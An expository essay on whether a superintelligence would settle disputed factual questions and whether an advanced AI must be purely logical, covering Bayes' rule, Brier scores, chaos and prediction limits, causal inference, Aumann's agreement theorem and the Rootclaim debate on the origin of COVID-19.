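# Whether greater intelligence settles disputed facts, and whether an advanced AI must be purely logical

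## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about such minds for decades. One issue is whether a superintelligence would reliably get hard, disputed factual questions right. Another is whether it would have to be purely logical, or could have intuition, states that work like emotions, and inner workings quite unlike human reasoning.

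Accuracy and logic do not always go together, but popular pictures of advanced AI tend to assume they do and so answer both questions at once. In these pictures, people get facts wrong because feeling and habit interfere with their logic, so a mind with better logic and no feelings would get the facts right. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members perform well or badly at their own work. Livestock judges and chess masters perform well, and on Sotala's account of expertise, much of their skill is recognising at once what kind of case they face. Astrologers perform badly, even though they can apply the rules of their craft with perfect consistency, because valid reasoning does not correct mistakes in its premises.

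### Intelligence and superintelligence

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) start from ten of these definitions, including Walter Bingham's from 1937, which describes intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. They generalise the idea in their own working definition, which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can deal with a familiar problem through experience alone, and an agent with unlimited time can try every possible answer until one works. An intelligent agent therefore stands out by how fast it learns and adapts to new problems within the limits they set.

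Legg and Hutter also state the definition mathematically. At each step, an agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect to collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by its results. They treat it as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, but they require no particular set of capacities, and some minds might succeed through ones that humans lack. The definition therefore doesn't require logic, and it requires true beliefs only where they serve a goal. For example, being wrong about who wrote a disputed manuscript doesn't hinder an agent whose goals never depend on the answer.

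In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the most gifted people in almost every field, from creative work in science to dealing with others. It could run on anything from a single computer to cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom's 2014 book, as Sotala summarises it, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

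The definition is comparative, so a superintelligence can outdo every living historian on some question and still get it wrong, if historians do little better than guess. The definition also mentions "general wisdom". If wisdom includes being right about disputed matters, a superintelligence is right about them by definition, but it remains doubtful whether such a mind could exist.

### Five kinds of contested factual question

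A contested factual question has a true answer, but informed people disagree about what it is. Their reasons vary, and extra intelligence addresses some much more directly than others. Most cases fall into five categories.

1. The evidence is missing. Historians still argue over whether Richard III of England had his two nephews killed in 1483, and nothing that survives settles the matter. Lost traces do this to questions about the past, and chaos, the growth of tiny unmeasured differences into large ones, does it to questions about the future.
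2. The proof or computation is too hard. The rules of chess already fix whether White can force a win from the opening position. Most masters expect a draw with best play, a few have argued for White, and nobody can search enough positions to find out.
3. The question is causal or counterfactual. Would Japan have surrendered before the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs? Historians can read the government's records and still disagree, since no record shows a course of events that never took place.
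4. The evidence is strong but people resist it. Fossils, anatomy and DNA all support the conclusion that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, and many educated people who know of this evidence reject the conclusion anyway.
5. The dispute is partly about definitions or values. Is an amoeba intelligent? *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, points out that on a definition built on pursuing goals an amoeba is intelligent, and so is a thermostat. A stricter definition, which asks for flexible behaviour, excludes the thermostat and leaves the amoeba in doubt. Two biologists could agree on everything an amoeba does and still give opposite answers.

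Real disputes often fall into more than one category. Whether a higher minimum wage does more harm than good is partly a causal question about jobs and prices, and partly a value question about how to weigh a lost job against a better-paid one. Raw thinking power is most obviously useful where the obstacle is computation. Where people resist strong evidence, the answer is already available, and it is uncertain whether a more capable mind would accept it more readily.

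### Weighing evidence and scoring confidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence ought to change a belief. It combines the prior, which is the probability a reasoner gives a claim before seeing the evidence, with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. The rule is simplest in odds, where 1:4 means one chance for the claim to four against, or a probability of 20%.

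Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, explains it with a medical test given to a population that has one sick person for every four healthy ones. Suppose that the test comes back positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A positive result is then eight times as probable in a sick person, so the likelihood ratio is 8:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1:4) × 8 = 8:4 = 2:1

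Odds of 2:1 mean two chances in three, or 67%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among fifty people, ten are sick, and eight of those test positive. The other forty are healthy, and four of those test positive. So eight of the twelve people who test positive are sick.

Yudkowsky's own example uses a test that catches 90% of the sick but also gives a positive result for 30% of the healthy. It misses fewer patients than the test above, but a positive result is weaker evidence of sickness. The ratio is 3, so the odds after a positive result are 3:4, a probability of about 43%. The strength of evidence depends on how well it separates a claim from its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts this idea at the centre of Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

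The rule also shows where intelligence can help. A more intelligent reasoner may see that a piece of evidence is stronger than it looks, or think of a new rival hypothesis. But if the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however intelligent the reasoner is. The result also depends on the prior, which the rule does not supply. A reasoner who starts at 1:100 instead of 1:4, and agrees that the ratio is 8, ends at about 7%.

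A probability can be good or bad even when no single outcome proves it so. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

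The Brier score measures more than this. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters to predict whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His formula removes that temptation. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who rightly thinks rain is 80% likely will average 0.16 by saying 0.8 but 0.20 by claiming certainty, because the occasional large penalty outweighs the many perfect scores. Brier also scored ten actual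 forecasts from a period when it rained on three occasions out of ten. On the scale now in common use, which halves his original one, the forecaster scored about 0.10, while saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21. But both the formula and the test of calibration need known outcomes, and many contested questions, including the fate of Richard's nephews, never get one.

### Three meanings of "purely logical agent"

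Loosely speaking, a purely logical agent forms beliefs and chooses actions only by explicit valid inference. People usually mean something more specific by the phrase, and they use it for three quite different ideas.

By a "purely logical" agent, some people mean one that reasons only by deduction, accepting a conclusion only if it must be true whenever the premises are. Such an agent would make a poor scientist, because after seeing a thousand white swans it could conclude nothing about the next one unless somebody supplied the probabilities as premises.

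Economists and many AI theorists take a purely logical agent to be an expected-utility maximiser, meaning that its choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Offered a certain 4 or a 50% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, it takes the gamble, since half of 10 is 5. The description applies to the agent's choices, however it makes them. The main reason to expect advanced agents to fit it is a family of coherence arguments that an agent with inconsistent preferences undermines its own goals.

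In everyday use, "purely logical" describes an agent without emotion or intuition, a meaning familiar from Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. Intuition here means fast judgement from learned patterns, without explicit steps of inference. Emotion in a machine is meant in a functional sense, as an internal state that affects behaviour the way fear or affection does, whether or not the machine feels anything.

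A program that calculates income tax is purely logical in the deductive sense, because it applies its rules step by step, and in the everyday sense, because it has no moods. But it does not weigh probabilities or rank outcomes by value, so it is hard to see what it could be maximising.

Sotala takes a contrasting case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water did little, the room was hotter than it should have been, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into an unsuspected basement fire. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. He had not deduced that the crew should leave, but an expected-utility calculation would very plausibly have recommended the same choice, because stepping outside would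 do little harm and staying could kill the crew.

Maximising expected utility does not exclude emotion either, because the theory puts almost no limit on what an agent can value. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, all of which the man could have. If great intelligence is compatible with indifference to pain on Tuesdays, it should also be compatible with values shaped by grief or loyalty. Bostrom also allows that a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational in every domain, even in this practical sense, and that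 a very capable system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires.

### What the optimist and the sceptic claim

The optimist thinks that intelligence of this order would overcome every obstacle. Bostrom finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he expects it to do better than human thinkers on questions that reasoning and evidence can answer. It might also easily guard against some human biases. Some object that the world is too unpredictable for this. Sotala replies that prediction does have limits, but that this does not mean humans are anywhere near them. On the second question, the optimist sees inconsistency as a disadvantage that an agent able to inspect and repair itself would remove. Such an agent would rid its beliefs and preferences of contradictions, along with any moods and hunches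 that had caused them, and would end up close to a purely logical agent, at least in the expected-utility sense.

The sceptic doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit different lives, and that an extra ability can be a burden if it uses more energy or brings in more information to sift. A mind could therefore far surpass people in many respects without being an authority on a particular dispute. Sotala reports a related argument that, past some point, each gain in foresight takes exponentially more effort. Even Bostrom grants that an artificial mind may run a higher risk of mistakes that no human would make. As for logic, the sceptic says that any mind with limited time must settle most things quickly from learned patterns, so it will still use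 intuition however capable it becomes. The sceptic also says that achieving goals is compatible with having states that work like emotions.

A person can side with the optimist on one question and the sceptic on the other. Sotala comes close to this. He expects that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, and that much of the improvement would come from better pattern recognition, the same ability the lieutenant used to get the crew out of the house.

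## What the available evidence allows any mind to conclude

The fire lieutenant saved his crew because something about the kitchen fire seemed wrong. If the basement fire had left the kitchen exactly as an ordinary kitchen fire would, even the best firefighter would have stayed inside. Similarly, nothing anyone can observe depends on the answers to some contested questions, so greater ability doesn't help anyone answer them.

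### Lost evidence

Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose a historian puts the odds at 3:1 that Richard III ordered the killing of his nephews, rather than that somebody else had them killed without his knowledge. Suppose also that the boys' jailer wrote letters naming the killer, and that all of them burned in an accidental fire. The absence of letters is equally probable whoever was guilty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 3:1. A colleague who began at 1:3 also stays there, and their disagreement now rests entirely on their priors.

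A missing record can still be evidence if its loss was more likely under one answer than another. Suppose the letters had a 60% chance of disappearing if the king was guilty, because he would have destroyed them, and a 20% chance if he was innocent. Their absence is then three times as likely if he was guilty, which raises the first historian's odds of guilt from 3:1 to 9:1. A more capable reasoner may notice this when others miss it, but it still needs surviving evidence to think the two probabilities differ. In the newsletter essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye argues that physical decay has erased most of the historical record, and that no ingenuity can reconstruct an event whose traces no longer exist.

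The ratio can also be 1 when no evidence has been lost. Raye's example is quantum mechanics, where several theories describe incompatible worlds but make identical predictions. Physicists who choose among them have to appeal to simplicity or explanatory depth. It is still worth checking that the predictions are identical, because some theories of how quantum states collapse predict faint effects that their rivals rule out, and experimenters are looking for those effects.

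### Chaos and long-range prediction

With questions about the future, the evidence may be plentiful and still not precise enough. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the first measurement is off by ε₀, the error after a time t is

ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, δ. That happens after a time of roughly

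t* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε₀)

When errors grow exponentially, the range of a forecast increases only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so better measurement extends it very little. Suppose that errors grow tenfold at each step and that a forecast is useless once the error reaches 1. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.001 lasts three steps. Measuring a million times more precisely reduces the starting error to 0.000000001, but the forecast lasts only six steps longer.

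Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos sets a low limit on some abilities, even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. In 1814 the mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore be certain of the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that this requires exact knowledge, because in a chaotic system approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Every instrument has finite precision, every calculation involves some numerical error, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum error that no engineering can remove.

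In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction among three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. If the ball strikes a disc slightly to one side of the expected spot, it meets a different slope and leaves at a different angle, so the gap between its real and predicted paths widens on the way to the next disc. With discs of this size and spacing, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, and nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. If the launcher were accurate only to a tenth of a millimetre, an error a million times larger, prediction would fail after about three bounces.

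The planets behave the same way, but more slowly. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) reports that a 1 mm difference in starting position grows to the distance from the Earth to the sun in 163 million years. At that rate, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than 12 million years. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) puts the limit for accurate prediction at a few tens of millions of years, and adds that in simulations, planets can collide or be thrown out of the system before the sun dies.

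Heninger and Johnson put the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, after which they say historical averages do better than simulations. Meteorologists have more often said two weeks, and even this figure is now in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 by the weather model GraphCast so that each matched the later weather as closely as possible. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill lasted to 33 days in a subset tuned over a longer period. They had to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, so the method can't produce a real month-long forecast. When they gave the same conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, so much of the adjustment was probably correcting GraphCast's own errors. Still,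 the study suggests that the limit may be well beyond what current forecasts achieve.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to solar storms, the human brain, and probably markets. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. But AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable, partly because not everything in a brain is chaotic.

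Many general facts about chaotic systems can still be predicted. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Madrid on a given afternoon next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than on an afternoon in January. Heninger and Johnson grant that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting such statistics, although in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. So chaos is a strong objection to claims to know exactly what will happen far ahead, but a weaker one to claims about averages, which are the subject of many disputes about the economy or the climate.

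### Causes that produce the same correlations

A reasoner can have complete and precise records and still not know what caused what. Suppose that a survey of 1,000 people gives these results:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 300 | 200 |
| Sleeps well | 100 | 400 |

On one account, bad sleep causes depression. Half the people sleep badly for reasons unrelated to depression, and 60% of them become depressed, compared with 20% of those who sleep well. On the other account, depression causes bad sleep. 400 people are depressed for reasons unrelated to sleep, and 75% of them sleep badly, compared with a third of everyone else. Both accounts produce exactly the numbers in the table, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. It would still be 1 if the survey had covered a million people.

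A small trial can show whether bad sleep causes depression or depression causes bad sleep, which no number of survey answers could do. Suppose doctors pick 100 people at random and give them a treatment that restores good sleep. If bad sleep causes depression, about 20 of them should be depressed afterwards, and if depression causes bad sleep, about 40 should be. A result of 22 would favour the first explanation by roughly 1,300 to 1.

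Real data usually contain more information than this. Records may show which problem came first, or include a third factor that fits only one of the accounts. Raye makes the more limited claim that no amount of observation alone can distinguish certain causal structures. To tell them apart, even a mind with all the data ever collected would have to change something in the world.

Cleverer use of existing data sometimes helps. When a weather forecast fails, the fault may lie in the starting conditions or in the model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found that correcting either one improved GraphCast's forecasts by a similar amount, and that mixtures of the two corrections worked about as well. They then added a second model, Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved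 both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, without any new observations of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim conclude only that the corrected starting conditions may be closer to the truth.

Counterfactual questions about a single event are harder still. Nobody can rerun August 1945 without the atomic bombs. Even a perfect trial on similar cases, if one were possible, would show the usual effect and leave some doubt about the effect in this case.

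### The case that people waste most of their data

None of this shows that people are close to the limit. In *That Alien Message*, a short story published on 22 May 2008, Yudkowsky argues that they are nowhere near it. In the story, the average IQ is 140 on today's scale, and the stars begin to flicker, one each second. People record about four million flickers in a month and a half, then nothing for ten years. They work out that the flickers form a picture of a five-dimensional space. When the second picture arrives, they begin to infer the physics of that space, and by the fifth they can predict nearly everything they see. The people in the story turn out to represent an AI, and the senders, who think far more slowly, represent the humans who built it.

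In the argument behind the story, Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data can teach only so much. One extra bit, a single yes or no, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is very generous, because thirty well-chosen bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and scientists usually need vastly more data than that. His most famous claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

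A computational physicist who writes as titotal has tested this claim in detail. Three frames could reveal a good deal, including that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object and that its speed is changing. After that, each frame adds less, because it mostly repeats the last. But the frames don't show what makes the apple fall. Masses might attract each other, the ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out moving air to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that contained no theory of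 gravity.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give these theories a high probability, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. Thinking of the right theory is itself an achievement, and a mind that did so from three frames would be extraordinary. But a contested question usually has its rival answers on the table already. What it lacks is a reason to choose between them, and on that point titotal's objection holds.

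History supports Yudkowsky's general point better than the apple does. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte cited the chemical composition of the stars as something people could never learn. Within thirty years scientists were identifying elements in the stars by splitting starlight, which people had always been able to see, into its colours and comparing it with light from heated substances on Earth. In the 1850s the physician John Snow realised that two companies were supplying water to neighbouring households in London, and that only one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. He compared cholera deaths among their customers, which gave him something close to an unplanned randomised trial. A superintelligence would presumably find many more cases like these, including some in archives that historians consider exhausted.

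### Experiments, time and control

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks this kind of optimism confuses intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Getting the data takes experiments on living things, and cells grow at the same speed however clever the experimenter is. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but somebody has to check them against the real process, which runs at its own speed.

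Kelly probably underrates what the literature contains. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence was a famous unsolved problem until 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold did it for many proteins with close to experimental accuracy. AlphaFold ran no experiments of its own, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years, so its success depended on the sort of slow work that Kelly describes.

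A better mind can also get more from each experiment. Suppose that a typical study of some question takes a year and yields a likelihood ratio of 2. Seven independent studies would give a combined ratio of 128. A researcher who devises a single one-year study with a ratio of 128 reaches the same ratio in one year instead of seven. That is a large gain, and Kelly himself expects AI to speed up science, but the study still takes a year.

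Readers of the AI Impacts posts also objected that an agent can often steer a system it cannot predict. As Heninger himself observes, professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that brings it back, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table and they don't have to calculate twelve bounces. Engineers confine the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors with fast corrections, without forecasting its motion far ahead. AI Impacts concedes that humans might also be controllable even if they are unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, because one could use it to show that humans have no great advantages either.

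These are good replies to the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence weak, but they give less support to the claim that it would get disputed facts right. A pinball player who keeps the ball on the ramp never finds out where it would have gone among the discs. A forecaster can make a forecast come true by controlling the outcome, but control doesn't help with outcomes the forecaster can't influence, including everything in the past.

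### Which disputes more intelligence can move

Extra intelligence can help most where the obstacle is a proof or a computation. In 2007 researchers proved by computer that draughts is a draw with perfect play, without needing any new facts about the world. Chess is vastly larger, and Raye points out that the number of possibilities in many practical problems grows exponentially with their size. Even a superintelligence might therefore never finish the proof for chess, although it would need no more data to do so.

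When people resist strong evidence, a more capable mind can reach a conclusion without new data, as long as it doesn't use its ability to argue the evidence away.

Better analysis or a previously unnoticed natural experiment will settle some causal disputes. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) lists noticing which variables matter among the things a superintelligence would do much better than people. Other causal disputes will stay open until somebody changes the suspected cause and observes the result. For a counterfactual about a single historical event, any mind can offer at most a better-founded probability.

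When evidence is missing, a more intelligent reasoner can improve on the existing answer only if people have overlooked or misread some surviving trace. It can also suggest where to dig or what to measure next. If nothing remains to find, it should leave the odds unchanged. Becoming more confident about the princes simply by thinking harder would be a mistake. The same applies to details of a chaotic future that no possible measurement could help predict, though waiting will eventually reveal the answer.

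In disputes about definitions or values, a superintelligence could separate out the factual questions and perhaps answer them, but no further data would settle the rest.

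## Why capable reasoners disagree about the same evidence

Two people can have the same evidence, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because they have to supply the rule's inputs themselves. They may start from different priors. They may disagree about a clue's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is under one hypothesis than under another. They may also agree about each clue alone but disagree about how independent the clues are, which determines whether they can simply multiply the ratios together.

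If two people assign the same likelihood ratio to each clue, the ratio between their odds stays where their priors put it, but disagreements about likelihood ratios can compound with each new clue. If one person's likelihood ratio is always twice the other's, ten clues multiply the ratio between their odds by 1,024.

### Clues that overlap

Suppose a detective gives odds of 1:100 that a man committed a robbery. Ten witnesses then tell her that they saw him nearby, and each statement is three times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the statements are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which raises them to about 590:1, a probability of 99.8%. She then learns that only two of the witnesses saw him, and that the other eight were repeating what those two had told them. The statements now multiply the original odds by only 3² = 9, which gives 9:100,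 a probability of about 8%.

The general rule for two clues is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first clue × ratio of the second clue, given the first

Once the detective has heard an eyewitness, she should expect the witness's friends to repeat the story whether or not the suspect is guilty, so their statements have a ratio of 1. Real clues often overlap only partly. If the ten statements amount to five independent ones, the probability is 71%. Two careful detectives could easily disagree about whether the right number is two, five or ten. Clues can also be stronger together than apart. Half a torn ticket in the suspect's pocket is weak evidence until the other half turns up at the scene.

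### When reasoners should agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two Bayesian reasoners have the same prior, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the reasoners have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

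Two detectives both start at even odds that a suspect is guilty, and then work separately. One finds evidence that is four times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent, and announces 80%. The other finds evidence that is twice as likely if the suspect is innocent, and announces 33%. Each knows where the other began, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence is without hearing what it was. If the two findings are independent, both detectives multiply 4 by ½ and arrive at odds of 2:1, or 67%. If they had started from different priors that they both knew, they could have exchanged evidence in the same way and still ended with different probabilities.

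Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement but not truth, since two people who share a bad prior can agree on a mistake.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that if two people with different priors see the same data, without limit, their predictions about further data will almost certainly converge. The result requires that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible.

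Suppose one person starts with odds of 1:1,000 on a claim and another with odds of 1,000:1. Both then see a series of independent clues, and they agree that each clue is three times as likely if the claim is true. After six clues, the doubter gives the claim a 42% chance and the believer is still almost certain. After ten, the doubter has reached 98%. But someone who started at exactly zero would never move, and Blackwell and Dubins give no general limit on how much evidence everyone else would need to reach agreement.

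Their result also concerns predictions, which can converge when explanations don't. Suppose an illness causes fever in 75% of patients. Two doctors don't yet know this rate, and are unsure whether the cause is a virus or a toxin. One is certain that a virus would cause fever in 75% of patients and a toxin in 25%. The other is certain of the opposite. As they see more cases, both will come to predict the next patient's chance of fever correctly, but the first will become surer that the cause is a virus, and the second that it is a toxin.

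A superintelligence would meet some of these conditions better than people do. Both theorems assume reasoners who see everything their evidence implies, and a more capable mind would come closer to that. It could also report its evidence in full and avoid giving zero probability to anything merely unlikely. But greater intelligence would not by itself give it the same prior as the people it disagreed with, or produce unlimited data about an event that happened once. Two copies of one AI system might satisfy Aumann's conditions quite well, but they would probably also make the same mistakes.

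### The Rootclaim debate on COVID-19

The origin of COVID-19 is an unusually well-documented example, because people on both sides have published their reasoning as numbers. Doctors in Wuhan, China, found the first known cases in December 2019. The virus may have passed naturally from an animal to a person (zoonotic spillover), or it may have come from a research-related accident, such as an infection in a laboratory or during the collection of samples. As Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* points out, an accident could have involved a natural, unaltered virus.

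Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from a laboratory leak, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted. The blogger Scott Alexander's *I. Saar’s COV-2* (2024) describes the debate. In each of three video sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The two sides had agreed on the judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in microbiology and immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge spent roughly a hundred hours on the case, and both decided for Miller and a natural origin.

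Miller relied most on evidence from the Huanan Seafood Market. He said that the first five confirmed patients were vendors there, that about half of the first forty had some link to it, and that cases inside it clustered where traders sold most of the wildlife. Wilf replied that doctors had looked harder for patients with links to the market, and that investigators had taken more samples from that area.

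Wilf's side pointed to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major centre of coronavirus research in the same city. Deigin also argued from the virus's furin cleavage site, a short sequence that helps it infect cells in the human airway. He said that none of the virus's roughly 1,500 known relatives has one, and that two years before the pandemic, scientists at the institute and in the United States had proposed adding such sites to viruses. Miller answered that human engineers would have been even less likely than nature to produce this particular site.

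The two sides disagreed from the start about how likely a natural pandemic was to begin in Wuhan. Miller put the chance at about 1.5% based on population, and argued that the city's role as a trade centre might raise it to between 5% and 10%. Whether an analyst builds this figure into the prior or treats it as the first piece of evidence, moving from 1.5% to 10% raises the odds of a natural origin relative to a leak nearly sevenfold.

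They disagreed much more about the market. Miller reasoned that a leaked virus could first appear anywhere in the city, and that about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so the chance of its first appearing there was one in 10,000. For him, the cluster of cases at the market therefore favored a natural origin by a factor of up to 10,000. Wilf objected that Miller's figure was only half of a likelihood ratio, which also depends on the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear at the market. He put that chance below 3%, because earlier spillovers had mostly happened elsewhere. He also thought it overconfident to put the chance after a leak below 1%, because the market was crowded and other seafood markets had seen early clusters. Dividing 3% by 1% gives a ratio of 3, and Wilf reduced it until the cluster was almost no evidence either way, because investigators had found no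 infected animal.

### Very large numbers

Wilf also had a general objection to ratios as large as 10,000. Suppose a prosecutor says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA at a crime scene. The true ratio is far smaller than a billion, because the chance of a laboratory mix-up or planted evidence is much higher than one in a billion. The chance that an argument is wrong therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. Alexander accepts this but shows that the reasoning can go too far. Someone could list a hundred absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, give each a 1% chance, and conclude that the sun probably won't rise.

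Because of this principle, Wilf gave the furin cleavage site a ratio of about 20 in favour of a leak, although he says he could have argued for a million. Miller gave it 50 in his own analysis. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complains that when the judges could not choose between two figures, they roughly averaged them, which favoured the side with the more extreme numbers.

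This complaint's arithmetic is correct. Suppose a judge took the geometric mean of each pair of figures. The market would favour a natural origin by about 170 to 1 and the cleavage site would favour a leak by about 30 to 1, so together they would favour a natural origin by more than 5 to 1. If Wilf had claimed a factor of a million for the cleavage site, the two clues together would have favoured a leak by about 40 to 1. But the judges say they did not decide this way. One wrote 30,000 words before offering a calculation, and doubted that the calculation was appropriate at all. The other reached the same answer by intuition and by Bayes' rule, and thought the numbers made his reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

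Dependence between clues also made the combined odds hard to calculate. Miller showed a slide that multiplied some twenty improbabilities and put the odds against a leak at about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1. Alexander uses two details of the cleavage site to show how multiplying can mislead. Perhaps there is one chance in ten that engineers would choose its unusual sequence, and one in twenty that they would add an unneeded building block in front of it. Multiplying gives one in 200. But scientists who make one odd choice may be testing odd designs in general. If half of those who chose the unusual sequence would also have added the extra block, the chance of both is one in twenty.

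Wilf also pointed out that overwhelming evidence should rarely appear on both sides. Anyone who accepts evidence favoring each theory by 10,000 to 1 must believe that a one-in-10,000 coincidence happened whichever theory is true, and should suspect a mistake. But some coincidences are normal. Among fifty independent features of a virus, one will typically look like a one-in-fifty accident, so it matters whether people picked out a feature before or after they had a theory it could support.

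### How far apart the estimates are

Alexander compared six Bayesian estimates, by Wilf, Miller, the two judges, himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because Alexander later accepted in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller's most extreme odds had been "100% trolling". Without Miller's estimate, the highest odds are about 10⁷ times the lowest, and without Wilf's as well, they are 50 times the lowest.

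A factor of 50 is still large, since a factor of 16 is enough to move someone from 80% confidence in a leak to 80% confidence in a natural origin. The four neutral analysts had also watched the same debate. Alexander left out an analysis by Michael Weissman, which favours a leak, because he found it too hard to translate into his table's terms, though he thought it was excellent. Including it might have widened the range considerably.

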